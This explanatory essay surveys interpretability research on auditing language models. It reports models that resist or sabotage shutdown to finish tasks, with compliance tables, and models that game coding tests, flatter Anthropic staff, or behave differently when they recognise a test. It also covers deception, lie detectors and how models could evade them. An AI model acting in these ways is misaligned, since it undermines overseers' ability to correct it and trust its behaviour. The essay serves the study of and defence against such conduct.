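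Individual cases show the same mixture. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, where it used features for AI governance to choose its questions. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and none of the internal tools exposed this. The agent discovered it by getting the model to write the user's messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

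Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce a good clue without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty did harm, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued. These results partly reflect the abilities of the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the internal tools.

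The audit's results also depend partly on the models it audited. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models unusual behaviours. They found that the method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools reveal the behaviour. Large differences remained after they allowed for how strongly each model showed it. Adding the behaviour during the model's ordinary later training often made it harder to find than adding it at the end, as most researchers do.

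Training can make a behaviour too hard to find as well as too easy. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark of models that each follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car with certain attributes. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of these models and found that learning the rule had damaged their general ability to hold a conversation. They then taught the same rules to fresh copies of the original model with a gentler method, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens's ability to reveal the rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on an undamaged one.

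### What fine-tuning changed

Model diffing is useful because developers often introduce faults such as sycophancy when they train a finished model further. Comparing the model's internals before and after this training lets them ignore most of what it already contained.

One way to do this is to compare the activations of a fine-tuned model and its original. Minder and colleagues (2025) ran both on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, averaged the difference between their activations, and translated it into words with Patchscopes. If the fine-tuning had been about baking, many of the words might concern baking even though the text did not. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent that could see such comparisons inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

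This is one of the clearer cases in which examining models' internals worked better than asking them questions. But the models were narrowly trained on a single subject, which leaves an unusually obvious trace. Knowing the subject is also only a first step towards knowing how the model will behave.

To get a list of separate changes, researchers can train a crosscoder on both models. A feature looks new if its direction for the original model has zero length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways in which this sign can be false. Both come from the penalty that keeps features sparse, which in the usual design is

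$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^{\text{original}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and the $d_i$ are its two directions.

In the first, called complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the original model has. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1, and its direction should have length 1 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the original. Training sets the direction's length $n$ in the original model to minimise $(0.2-n)^2+\lambda n$. With λ = 0.4, the best length is zero, while the tuned model's direction shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The feature then looks new in the crosscoder, although fine-tuning only made it stronger.

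The second is latent decoupling. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds a penalty of 2λ when it is active. Two separate features, each with one direction of length 1, add the same total penalty. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared version, so a concept that both models represent can appear in the list as exclusive to one.

Replacing the penalty with a top-k rule reduces these errors, but Barez and colleagues warn that some may persist, because fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction, and current dictionary methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating each supposedly new feature as a hypothesis. Steering can test such hypotheses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses it to test features that might explain why two unrelated models, such as Llama and Qwen, behave differently.

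Developers can also compare two models without reading their activations. Barez and colleagues describe work by Kempf and colleagues (2026), who had a language model read many pairs of responses and summarise how the two models differed. This did about as well as an SAE-based comparison on many measures, and it identified more abstract differences in behaviour.

Anthropic used another such method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which exaggerates whatever changed:

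$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}}=\text{logits}_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{new}}-\text{logits}_{\text{old}}).$$

If a token's logit rose from 1 to 2 between the old model and the new one, setting α to 1 raises it to 3. This may reveal tendencies too rare to show up in a normal test. The exaggerated model's responses described the invented scenarios as tests more often, and often earlier in the response, which was consistent with the SAE results. They were also blunter when users had their facts wrong, probably because training had reduced sycophancy.

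### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism so that they can finish a task. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated whether this was a sign of a survival drive. They answered the question for the models they tested by reading the models' written reasoning and rewriting the prompt, though it seems like the kind of question that calls for looking inside the model.

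In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro solves maths problems on a computer and runs a command to get each new one. After the third request, a message warns that the next request will shut the machine down. The team counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command again immediately. They tried each prompt 1,000 times:

| What the instructions included | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
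| A warning that shutdown may happen and the model must allow it | 84% |
| A statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, and news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The model's written reasoning explained the failures. The model had two instructions it could not both follow, and it looked for a way to save or submit its answers before shutdown. Its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures with the first prompt and 89% of the smaller number with the second.

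The team tested this explanation by changing the prompt, much as other researchers test a probe by changing an activation. They also removed the conflict by asking for the shutdown after the model had handed in its answers. Gemini complied every time. So did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both in this test and with the clarified instructions.

The explanation may not extend to every model. Palisade's own stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance but raised it in Grok 4, from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. DeepMind's team found Palisade's wording less effective than its own on the models it tested, but did not test Grok 4. Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It confirms that the wording matters a great deal. It also found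 that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, the opposite of what one would expect.

People also disagree about what the result means. One reader of DeepMind's post objected that a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, so the fear never depended on a special survival drive. The reader added that these models acted on that reason until they were explicitly told not to, and that developers can't forbid every harmful shortcut in advance. Another participant replied that a goal that comes from the prompt, and that a clear instruction can override, is much less dangerous than one the model carries into every situation. DeepMind's team does not claim to have ruled out a mild preference for survival, but argues that this environment can't reveal one because ambiguous instructions have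 such a large effect.

This method depends on honest written reasoning, as does a lie detector that reads text. Changing the prompt gives some protection, because predictions based on a false explanation would probably have been wrong about the effects.

### Use before release

Anthropic believes that its investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. It recommended that such audits become standard and has continued to do them. Its natural language autoencoders helped it trace Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language in early 2026. An unofficial summary of the report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4b*, also lists analyses of the model's internals.

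Evaluation awareness remains a concern. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. These examples all come from one company, which also employs many of the researchers who developed the methods, so they aren't evidence that such audits have become normal practice.

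### Comparing the agendas

Lie detection and the work on evaluation awareness both depend on finding a direction in a model's activations, but the evaluation awareness results are easier to check. Anthropic could steer the model and count the deleted files, whereas someone testing a lie detector needs to know which statements were lies. Auditors of models deliberately trained to have a fault can also check their findings, although finding a planted fault may be poor preparation for finding one that arose unintentionally. Researchers did not need to trace a circuit to get their main result in any of these cases.

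| Problem | Methods tried | What did most of the work | Understanding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a model behave well only because it recognises a test? | SAE features, subtraction vectors, amplified logits | Steering, after an SAE had suggested some of the directions | Which directions affect the behaviour, but not how |
| Does a model have a hidden objective? | Chat, special prompting, steering, SAEs, logit lens, activation oracles | In AuditBench, large numbers of varied prompts | Enough clues to form a hypothesis and test it in conversation |
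| What did fine-tuning change? | Activation differences, SAEs, crosscoders, comparing outputs | Activation differences for narrow training; no clear winner otherwise | What the changed features mean, and whether the model uses them |
| Why does a model resist shutdown? | Reading its reasoning, changing the prompt | Both together | How the model interpreted its instructions |
| Is a model lying? | Probes, follow-up questions, text judges, feature dictionaries, circuits | Text judges when the text reveals the lie, probes when it does not | A signal that follows lying and not something that merely accompanies it |

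## Should researchers pursue full understanding or narrow problems?

Researchers got their main results on evaluation awareness, hidden objectives and shutdown resistance without tracing a circuit, so it's fair to ask whether anyone still needs to explain a whole network. Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published opposing answers within about a week of each other in December 2025.

### The pragmatic case

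In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explains why it no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team wants the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to go well, and it wants its research to help with that within about ten years. It came to doubt that reverse engineering would help in time.

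The doubts about reaching full understanding are partly technical. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave part of every activation unexplained, and larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones missed, so the unexplained part contains real information. Removing a component to learn what it does is unreliable because backup components can take over. Most techniques also work poorly on models that reason at length and use tools, partly because these models sample each token at random, and gradients can't pass through a random choice.

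Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had only predicted, so the team could study it directly. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises Nanda's change of mind as a move from a small chance of an enormous benefit to a large chance of a moderate one.

The team's method starts with a goal for future models and works back to something measurable today. Suppose researchers want to know whether a future model is safe. They choose an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They can't measure this in a model that doesn't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a current model. A proxy task is good if success on it would make them more confident that they had moved towards the North Star.

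The team learned this from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. Researchers found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but nobody could say what the slightly smaller error allowed an SAE to do. The team learned far more from trying to use SAEs for tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where an ordinary probe did better.

Proxy tasks can also test understanding. If a researcher thinks that one direction controls refusal, she can predict that removing it will make the model comply with harmful requests, then test this. Google DeepMind asks only that the test not depend entirely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, showing that a vector made from prompts about testing increases blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature with a label about testing affects the output.

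Some projects start from the proxy task. In one, which the team calls a focused project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading clue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several failed ideas, they succeeded by removing the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations.

An exploratory project starts with curiosity and ends with a proxy task. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason at length with the model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The original model was also fairly good at this if someone wrote "Wait" for it. They guessed that it already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they had the original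 model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Google DeepMind recommends setting a time limit for exploration, ideally two weeks, and dropping the idea if no proxy task can confirm it by then. For both kinds of project, the team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. It gives the example of shutdown resistance, where those two methods were enough.

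The team acknowledges that this programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, since it includes controlling a model through its internals without understanding it, and understanding a model without looking inside it. The team describes ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several, but claims that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good by working on proxy tasks. That claim depends on the team's priorities, and someone who mainly wants a scientific understanding of networks has less reason to accept it.

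### The ambitious case

Gao, first author on the weight-sparse transformers work, still thinks researchers should try to understand networks fully. Gao gives two reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), noting that the views are personal and not OpenAI's.

The first is an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a fault by making her program print a few values at a time, but she learns only a little from each printout and has to guess where to look. A debugger lets her inspect the running program, and she may discover that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations of a model, for example that it is honest or that it is scheming, predict the same behaviour. The argument is strongest when nobody knows what the problem is, because a proxy task requires someone to specify the problem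 first.

The second reason is that AGI will probably be very different from today's models. Developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares using such a method to fixing a bug by changing vaguely relevant settings until it goes away.

The ambitious programme has no agreed definition of full understanding, but Gao argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. One way is to test explanations of features. Researchers describe when a feature should be active, predict its strength from that description alone, and replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the description is complete, the model should perform as well as before. Suppose a feature is described as "legal text" but also responds to Korean. The predicted value for a Korean sentence is then zero, and the model performs worse on Korean if it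 was using the feature there.

Another measure is circuit faithfulness. Its strict form is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with others that their explanation treats as interchangeable. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour shouldn't change. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures devised so far, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and tighten them. This creates an incentive problem, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier ones.

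Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The test for the sparse models is also slightly stricter, because it replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training text rather than over similar sentences.

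Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable, while GPT-2 small is an ordinary model. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao thinks the techniques can probably be extended to existing models, and suggests aiming first for a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1. Patterns discovered in that model might make the next one easier to explain.

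In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, instead aims for reliable diagnosis. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably detect a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive. Developers would scan a model, treat the fault with further training, and scan again. Anthropic's target is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

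A doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the patient's brain produces thoughts, so this goal doesn't obviously require the complete account that Gao wants. But Amodei expects to reach it through features and circuits, which in 2025 covered very few of a model's concepts. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, at most about 3% of the billion or more concepts that Amodei thought even a small model might contain.

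He would bet strongly that researchers will be able to reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore calls for more researchers, and for export controls on chips that might give democracies more time. If both forecasts are right, the ambitious programme could succeed too late for the first systems that need it.

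### Is full understanding possible?

One reader of Gao's post asked what full understanding would mean, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. It might mean being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But being certain of an answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes it, which again requires knowing the whole model. If the goal is only a more reliable answer than other methods give, it's unclear how it differs from the pragmatic goal. The reader still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they seem likely to produce new abilities and to apply to future systems.

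Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and argue that the whole attempt at reverse engineering is mistaken. AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists don't forecast by tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could explain the model, the model could probably have been far smaller. A summary also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

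Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been close to nothing and that the field should get fewer resources. Their examples include a neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. They also cite a 2023 study in which a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

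The argument about length is convincing when applied to a whole model, but weaker when applied to particular behaviours. For example, a person can follow the entire circuit that a sparse model uses to close quotation marks. But explaining a large model this way would require a huge number of such explanations, and circuits often fail to transfer even between variants of one task.

Their historical record is less fair. It includes saliency maps, although Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuit research from them. It also ends in May 2025, so it omits Anthropic's later work steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check its behaviour in tests and tracing Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language to faulty training data.

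Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to keep looking inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit of analysis and uses them to monitor or change behaviour. Hendrycks has worked on this approach. It covers much of what other researchers do with probes and steering, so it belongs to mechanistic interpretability in the broad sense. Their objection about unusual cases applies to it too. A single direction for honesty is an even simpler summary than a circuit, and several probes for detecting lies gave the wrong answer when honesty conflicted with obedience.

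In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues against general pessimism about understanding neural networks. He points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanations will be short enough to use.

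Potts is less optimistic about safety. In August 2025, he could not name a case where interpretability had clearly made AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI changed the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix it. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would pay for a massive amount of adversarial testing now and invest in interpretability for the time when those tests stop working. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a few weeks after he said this, resembled a case where such tests had stopped working.

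### Can researchers plan for impact?

Planning research around its expected impact may prevent discoveries. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The commenter also worried that work on problems such as evaluation awareness may shift from making models safer to producing evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders.

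Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that people can greatly reduce the risks from AI without a fundamental theory of intelligence. The first commenter did not claim that everyone will die without such a theory, but preferred research based on principles because developers could recognise a success before deploying a system. With engineering fixes, they might have to deploy it to find out whether they had been lucky.

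Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for curiosity-driven research, since a list of famous successes leaves out the curious people who found nothing. Potts's examples have the same problem. One of them is number theory, which people considered irrelevant until modern encryption needed it. But that took a very long time, and the pragmatists want results within ten years.

Linguists used probes to study grammar long before anyone used them to detect lies, and SAEs built on research into images and the visual cortex. Researchers who cared only about AI safety would have had to invent both. But the linguists had a definite question and labelled examples to measure success against, much as a pragmatist would want. Some probes also require only subtracting one average activation from another, which is simple enough that someone working on lie detection might well have thought of it.

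Attribution graphs are a better example in favor of pursuing full understanding. Someone who only wanted to detect lies would have had little reason to train the cross-layer transcoders used to build them. So far, though, researchers working on narrow problems have managed without these graphs.

Google DeepMind presents the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a good example of pragmatic research, but reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began the work out of curiosity about what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

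Optimising for the result would have done harm in this case, because the team might have found a vector that made the model misbehave often, but for reasons unrelated to testing. DeepMind's team accepts that Lindsey's approach works unusually well for his group, which has early access to new models and good judgement about what to pursue, but doubts that most researchers have those advantages.

The example is also weaker evidence for simple methods than it seems. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses it to argue that simple steering beat more complex methods. Anthropic's report supports only the conclusion that SAE features had no clear advantage, and the researchers got the idea for some of the steering directions from an SAE.

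A different worry, which a critic of the pivot raised in 2026, is that the pragmatic approach judges interpretability research against simpler methods that don't require the extra effort of using a model's internals. Projects then continue if they improve a score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The critic thinks researchers should commit either to understanding or to the score, and gives natural language autoencoders as an example of failing at both, because nobody can trace a description back to a particular part of the activation, and the description may be invented.

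The risk is real, but researchers can sometimes pursue both goals at once. Von Klinski and colleagues used scores to discover that lie probes were responding to disobedience, so the same experiment measured performance and improved understanding. The autoencoders have also had some success, pointing people to faulty training data. Their output would be poor evidence by itself, but it was a useful source of ideas because people could check the data.

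### Can a proxy be gamed?

A researcher who improves a proxy score may be adapting to the quirks of the test. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions in a model's written reasoning, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

A simple calculation shows how much choosing the best score can mislead. Suppose a detector's benchmark score $S$, measured from the average, is the sum of its real usefulness $U$ and an advantage $Q$ that exists only on that benchmark. If $U$ and $Q$ are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, then

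$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid S]=\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_Q^2}\,S,$$

where $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_Q$ measure how much each varies between detectors. If the two vary equally, a detector that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better in real use. If the benchmark advantage varies twice as much as real usefulness, the expected improvement falls to 2 points. Trying more detectors produces a higher winning score, but the same share of it is an illusion.

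Researchers should keep testing a detector on new kinds of data and replace the proxy when it stops matching the goal. For lie detection, Google DeepMind says it would be reasonable not to work on the problem until researchers have better natural examples of deception. It also criticises a proxy task it admires, the auditing game, in which teams looked for a model's secret goal. The teams had training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good search tool could find the answer. Searching the data might not work for a model whose goal arose by accident.

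The ambitious programme has the same problem, because its measures are proxies too. An incomplete circuit can still get a good faithfulness score, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small showed. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in the current measures and replace them, which is close to what the pragmatists advise.

A model can also defeat a proxy by learning to evade a detector that developers use in training. One commenter on Gao's post argues that this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become, because the detector's signal stops working if people use it too much. Someone who understood why the model deceived could correct the cause instead, and a deeper explanation might be harder to evade. This is plausible but unproven, since a model under pressure to make one circuit look harmless might do the same computation somewhere else.

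### Will the results apply to stronger models?

Neither side can test its methods on the models it worries about most. Cooney's results give the pragmatists some encouragement because lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models, but only when a prompt had asked the model to lie. Google DeepMind argues that dangerous AI will probably resemble current language models if it arrives soon, and that researchers used to studying the newest systems should be able to adapt if it arrives later and works differently.

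Gao would reply that knowing why a method works makes it easier to predict when it will fail. An example from Wiblin's interview with Nanda supports this. ROME, the technique for editing facts, can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gives train directions to Rome, so the edit seems to have replaced the old fact. But researchers found that mentioning the tower before asking where Barack Obama was born could make an edited model answer "Rome". The edit had apparently added a new association strong enough to overpower the old one, and it affected unrelated answers.

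The same problem matters much more when developers try to make a model forget something dangerous. The model may pass every test of whether it has forgotten how to make a bioweapon, even though the knowledge is only suppressed. If the developer publishes the weights, someone else may be able to remove the suppression. Developers who know how the edit works can predict this risk, which the original tests miss. But Nanda could explain the danger with a rough picture of how a model looks up facts, so the example supports pursuing partial understanding more than a complete account.

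The ambitious programme's findings may also fail to transfer, because its clearest explanations come from small models. Google DeepMind no longer recommends models like GPT-2 small for exploration, since a researcher could spend months on a peculiarity that larger models don't share. Gao's plan solves this problem only if the patterns in an interpretable GPT-1 recur in larger networks, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

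### Could automation make full understanding affordable?

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to interpret each sparse circuit by hand, which is far too slow for explaining everything a large model does. Some supporters of the ambitious programme therefore expect AI systems to do most of the interpretation. Parts of it already take much less human effort, because language models can label features and annotate attribution graphs.

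Checking the results is harder to automate. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%. For 30 million features, that would mean reviewing 1.5 million explanations, which at one minute each would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. A far smaller sample would be enough to estimate how often the explanations are wrong, but not to find a handful of wrong ones that hide something dangerous. If there were 20 of these, even the 5% sample would be expected to include only one.

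A single labelling model can repeat the same mistake on every feature, whereas human researchers tend to make different mistakes. Barez and colleagues also warn that if developers use automatic explanations to improve the next model, and then use that model to write more explanations, errors can reinforce themselves while the scores keep rising. The survey recommends automatic interventions, which can catch some of these errors.

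Automation has therefore helped researchers more with proposing explanations than with verifying them. It also hasn't fixed the gaps in the methods, such as attribution graphs not explaining attention. If AI systems take over more of the analysis, researchers would benefit most from better ways to test explanations. Gao's stricter measures would then be useful even to people who doubt that anyone will ever fully understand a large model.

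### Dividing the effort

In their survey, Barez and colleagues rate pragmatic interpretability as quick to have an impact and easy to apply to large models, and the ambitious programme as slow and hard to scale but more robust to a deceptive model. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. They recommend the ambitious programme to people who want to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour, and the pragmatic one to people who need safety measures soon. They leave open how to divide money and researchers between the two.

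The current division is uncertain too. Arb Research estimates that reverse engineering has about three times as many researchers as pragmatic interpretability, but many practical projects appear under other headings. Google DeepMind says it is hard to tell whether reverse engineering is overcrowded. Its case for moving the next researcher depends heavily on its impression that most people in the field follow their curiosity. Nanda also told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability as a whole is probably too popular compared with other AI safety research, so a researcher who leaves reverse engineering need not stay in the field.

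If a lie detector only guides an auditor, another month of varied tests will probably help more than a month of tracing attention heads. But more tests of the same kind won't be enough for a company that wants to treat the absence of an alert as proof of honesty. The ambitious programme is one of the few attempts to provide the further evidence needed.

Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving two teams the same lie detector and the same time to predict where it will fail. One team would study the mechanism, and the other would write new test cases. A third group would check both sets of predictions on a model that neither team had seen. If the first team found failures that the second missed, Gao's argument would have the kind of practical support that the pragmatists ask for.
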